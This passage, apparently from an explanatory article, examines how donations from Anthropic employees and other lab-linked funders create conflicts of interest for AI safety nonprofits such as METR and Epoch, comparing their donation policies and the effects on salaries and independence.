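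Other large funders already have money in frontier labs. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were also early investors in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so they wouldn't profit from it personally. The nonprofit presumably still has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

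Nonprofits are usually advised to diversify their funders, but a grantee that replaces some of Coefficient's money with gifts from Anthropic's staff, the OpenAI Foundation and Tallinn may make its income more dependent on the price of AI shares.

### Donors who own part of the company

A donor who never asks for anything can still create a conflict of interest, because the nonprofit's staff can work out for themselves how their findings could affect its funding. Suppose the nonprofit in the example tests one of Anthropic's models, finds something alarming and publishes it. If the news lowers Anthropic's share price by 10%, the nonprofit's yearly gifts fall by $600,000, or one and a half salaries.

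Anthropic gives employees special shares that carry votes on certain matters, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and the number of votes depends almost entirely on how many shares a person has pledged to charity. Together, these employees and the founders can overrule the trust meant to oversee Anthropic. A nonprofit's most generous supporters at Anthropic may therefore be the employees with the most votes there.

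Anthropic has recognised part of the problem. In its updated safety policy, announced in February 2026, it recommends that the leading companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He pointed out that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A rule about a reviewer's own investments wouldn't be enough, because a reviewer can own no Anthropic shares and still get most of its budget from people who do.

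Nonprofits have handled this quite differently. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". That rule would apparently allow donations from an Anthropic engineer uninvolved in METR's work, but METR says it has generally been much stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality and its reputation for impartiality. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policies on donations from lab employees when Transformer wrote about them in March.

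These differences partly reflect the work each nonprofit does. Readers will give little weight to METR's judgement that a model is safe enough if they suspect that the model's owners paid for it. A nonprofit that runs training courses or studies small models can accept a lab employee's money with much less risk. Epoch is a harder case because investors and governments use its figures to judge how fast the labs are improving, so a lab could benefit from looking good in them. Epoch therefore has to rely on people being able to check its data.

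Having no policy on these donations is risky because the board then has to write one while someone is offering it $5 million. A policy that covers only direct donations would miss money given through pooled funds. If Anthropic employees give to a fund that Coefficient or Longview manages, and the fund pays a nonprofit, the nonprofit may not know whose money it has.

### What such donors may prefer to fund

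Critics worry more about which organisations donors choose than about donors giving orders. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". According to Transformer, groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, are unlikely to receive much, and donors will probably favour nonprofits that test models, study alignment or write rules that companies can accept. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests.

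Berger denies that Coefficient belongs to Anthropic's camp. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith, adding that it has no personal stake in the quarrels between the labs' leaders. Karnofsky defends favoring ways to reduce risk that don't slow companies down, since companies are more likely to adopt them. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who is usually a severe critic of effective altruism, would welcome employees spending their money on improving their own industry, because they know it better than anything else they might fund. But he thinks paying people to hold you accountable is inherently risky.

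Both sides have a point, and neither has much evidence yet. A donor who works at Anthropic probably took the job because they think a careful company at the frontier does more good than harm. Anyone who believes that will sincerely prefer research that helps such a company over a campaign to shut it down, so donors can produce a lopsided field without being corrupt. Coefficient's refusal to fund PauseAI might reflect a similar sincere disagreement, or a low opinion of the organisation.

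Salaries could make the imbalance worse. If lab employees' gifts let an alignment research group pay $500,000 while a nonprofit that criticises the labs can offer only $200,000, the critics will struggle to keep staff with technical backgrounds. Readers might then attribute the critics' weaker work to a weak case rather than a lack of technical staff. Other donors could correct the imbalance, and Coefficient has asked them to, but Transformer points out that this won't happen if Anthropic's employees leave their giving decisions to Coefficient.

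A nonprofit can also lose credibility with people outside the field. The same forum commenter warned that opponents could easily portray nonprofits funded this way as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders. A legislator who hears this about METR or Redwood is unlikely to check the terms of each gift. Transformer has its own interest in this question. Its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refuses money from frontier labs and their employees, but its main funder is Coefficient.

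### Whether refusing the money makes it harder to pay well

METR turns down most money from the labs and their executives, but still offers base salaries close to the labs'. So refusing that money doesn't rule out good pay. But METR is one of the best-known nonprofits in the field, and other donors can afford to fund it. A new evaluator with the same rule would have to compete with METR for those donors.

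Suppose an evaluator wants to pay 25 researchers $400,000 each but turns down $2 million a year from Anthropic employees. If no other donor fills the gap, it has to pay each researcher $80,000 less or employ five fewer.

The evaluator could compromise by limiting donations from any one lab's staff to, say, 10% of its budget, publishing the names of large donors, and accepting only cash from shares that the donor-advised fund has already sold. Accepting only cash would protect money it has already received from changes in the share price, but next year's gifts would still depend on that price. None of these measures would satisfy someone who thinks an evaluator shouldn't take money from a lab's shareholders at all.

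Funders working together could solve more of the problem than a nonprofit can alone. Anthropic employees could take over funding training programmes and university research, where the conflict of interest is small, and Coefficient could move the money it saved to evaluators. The evaluators would stay independent of donors whose employer they assess, without having to pay their staff less. A crash in Anthropic's share price could still hurt them, because the training programmes would then ask Coefficient for help again.

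Without some arrangement like this, nonprofits that accept lab employees' money can outbid those that refuse it. If nonprofits that accept it pay researchers $500,000 a year and an evaluator that refuses it can afford only $350,000, the evaluator will lose researchers to organisations that don't evaluate models. A funder who wants evaluators to follow METR's example would have to cover the $150,000 difference for each researcher, or $3.75 million a year for a staff of 25.
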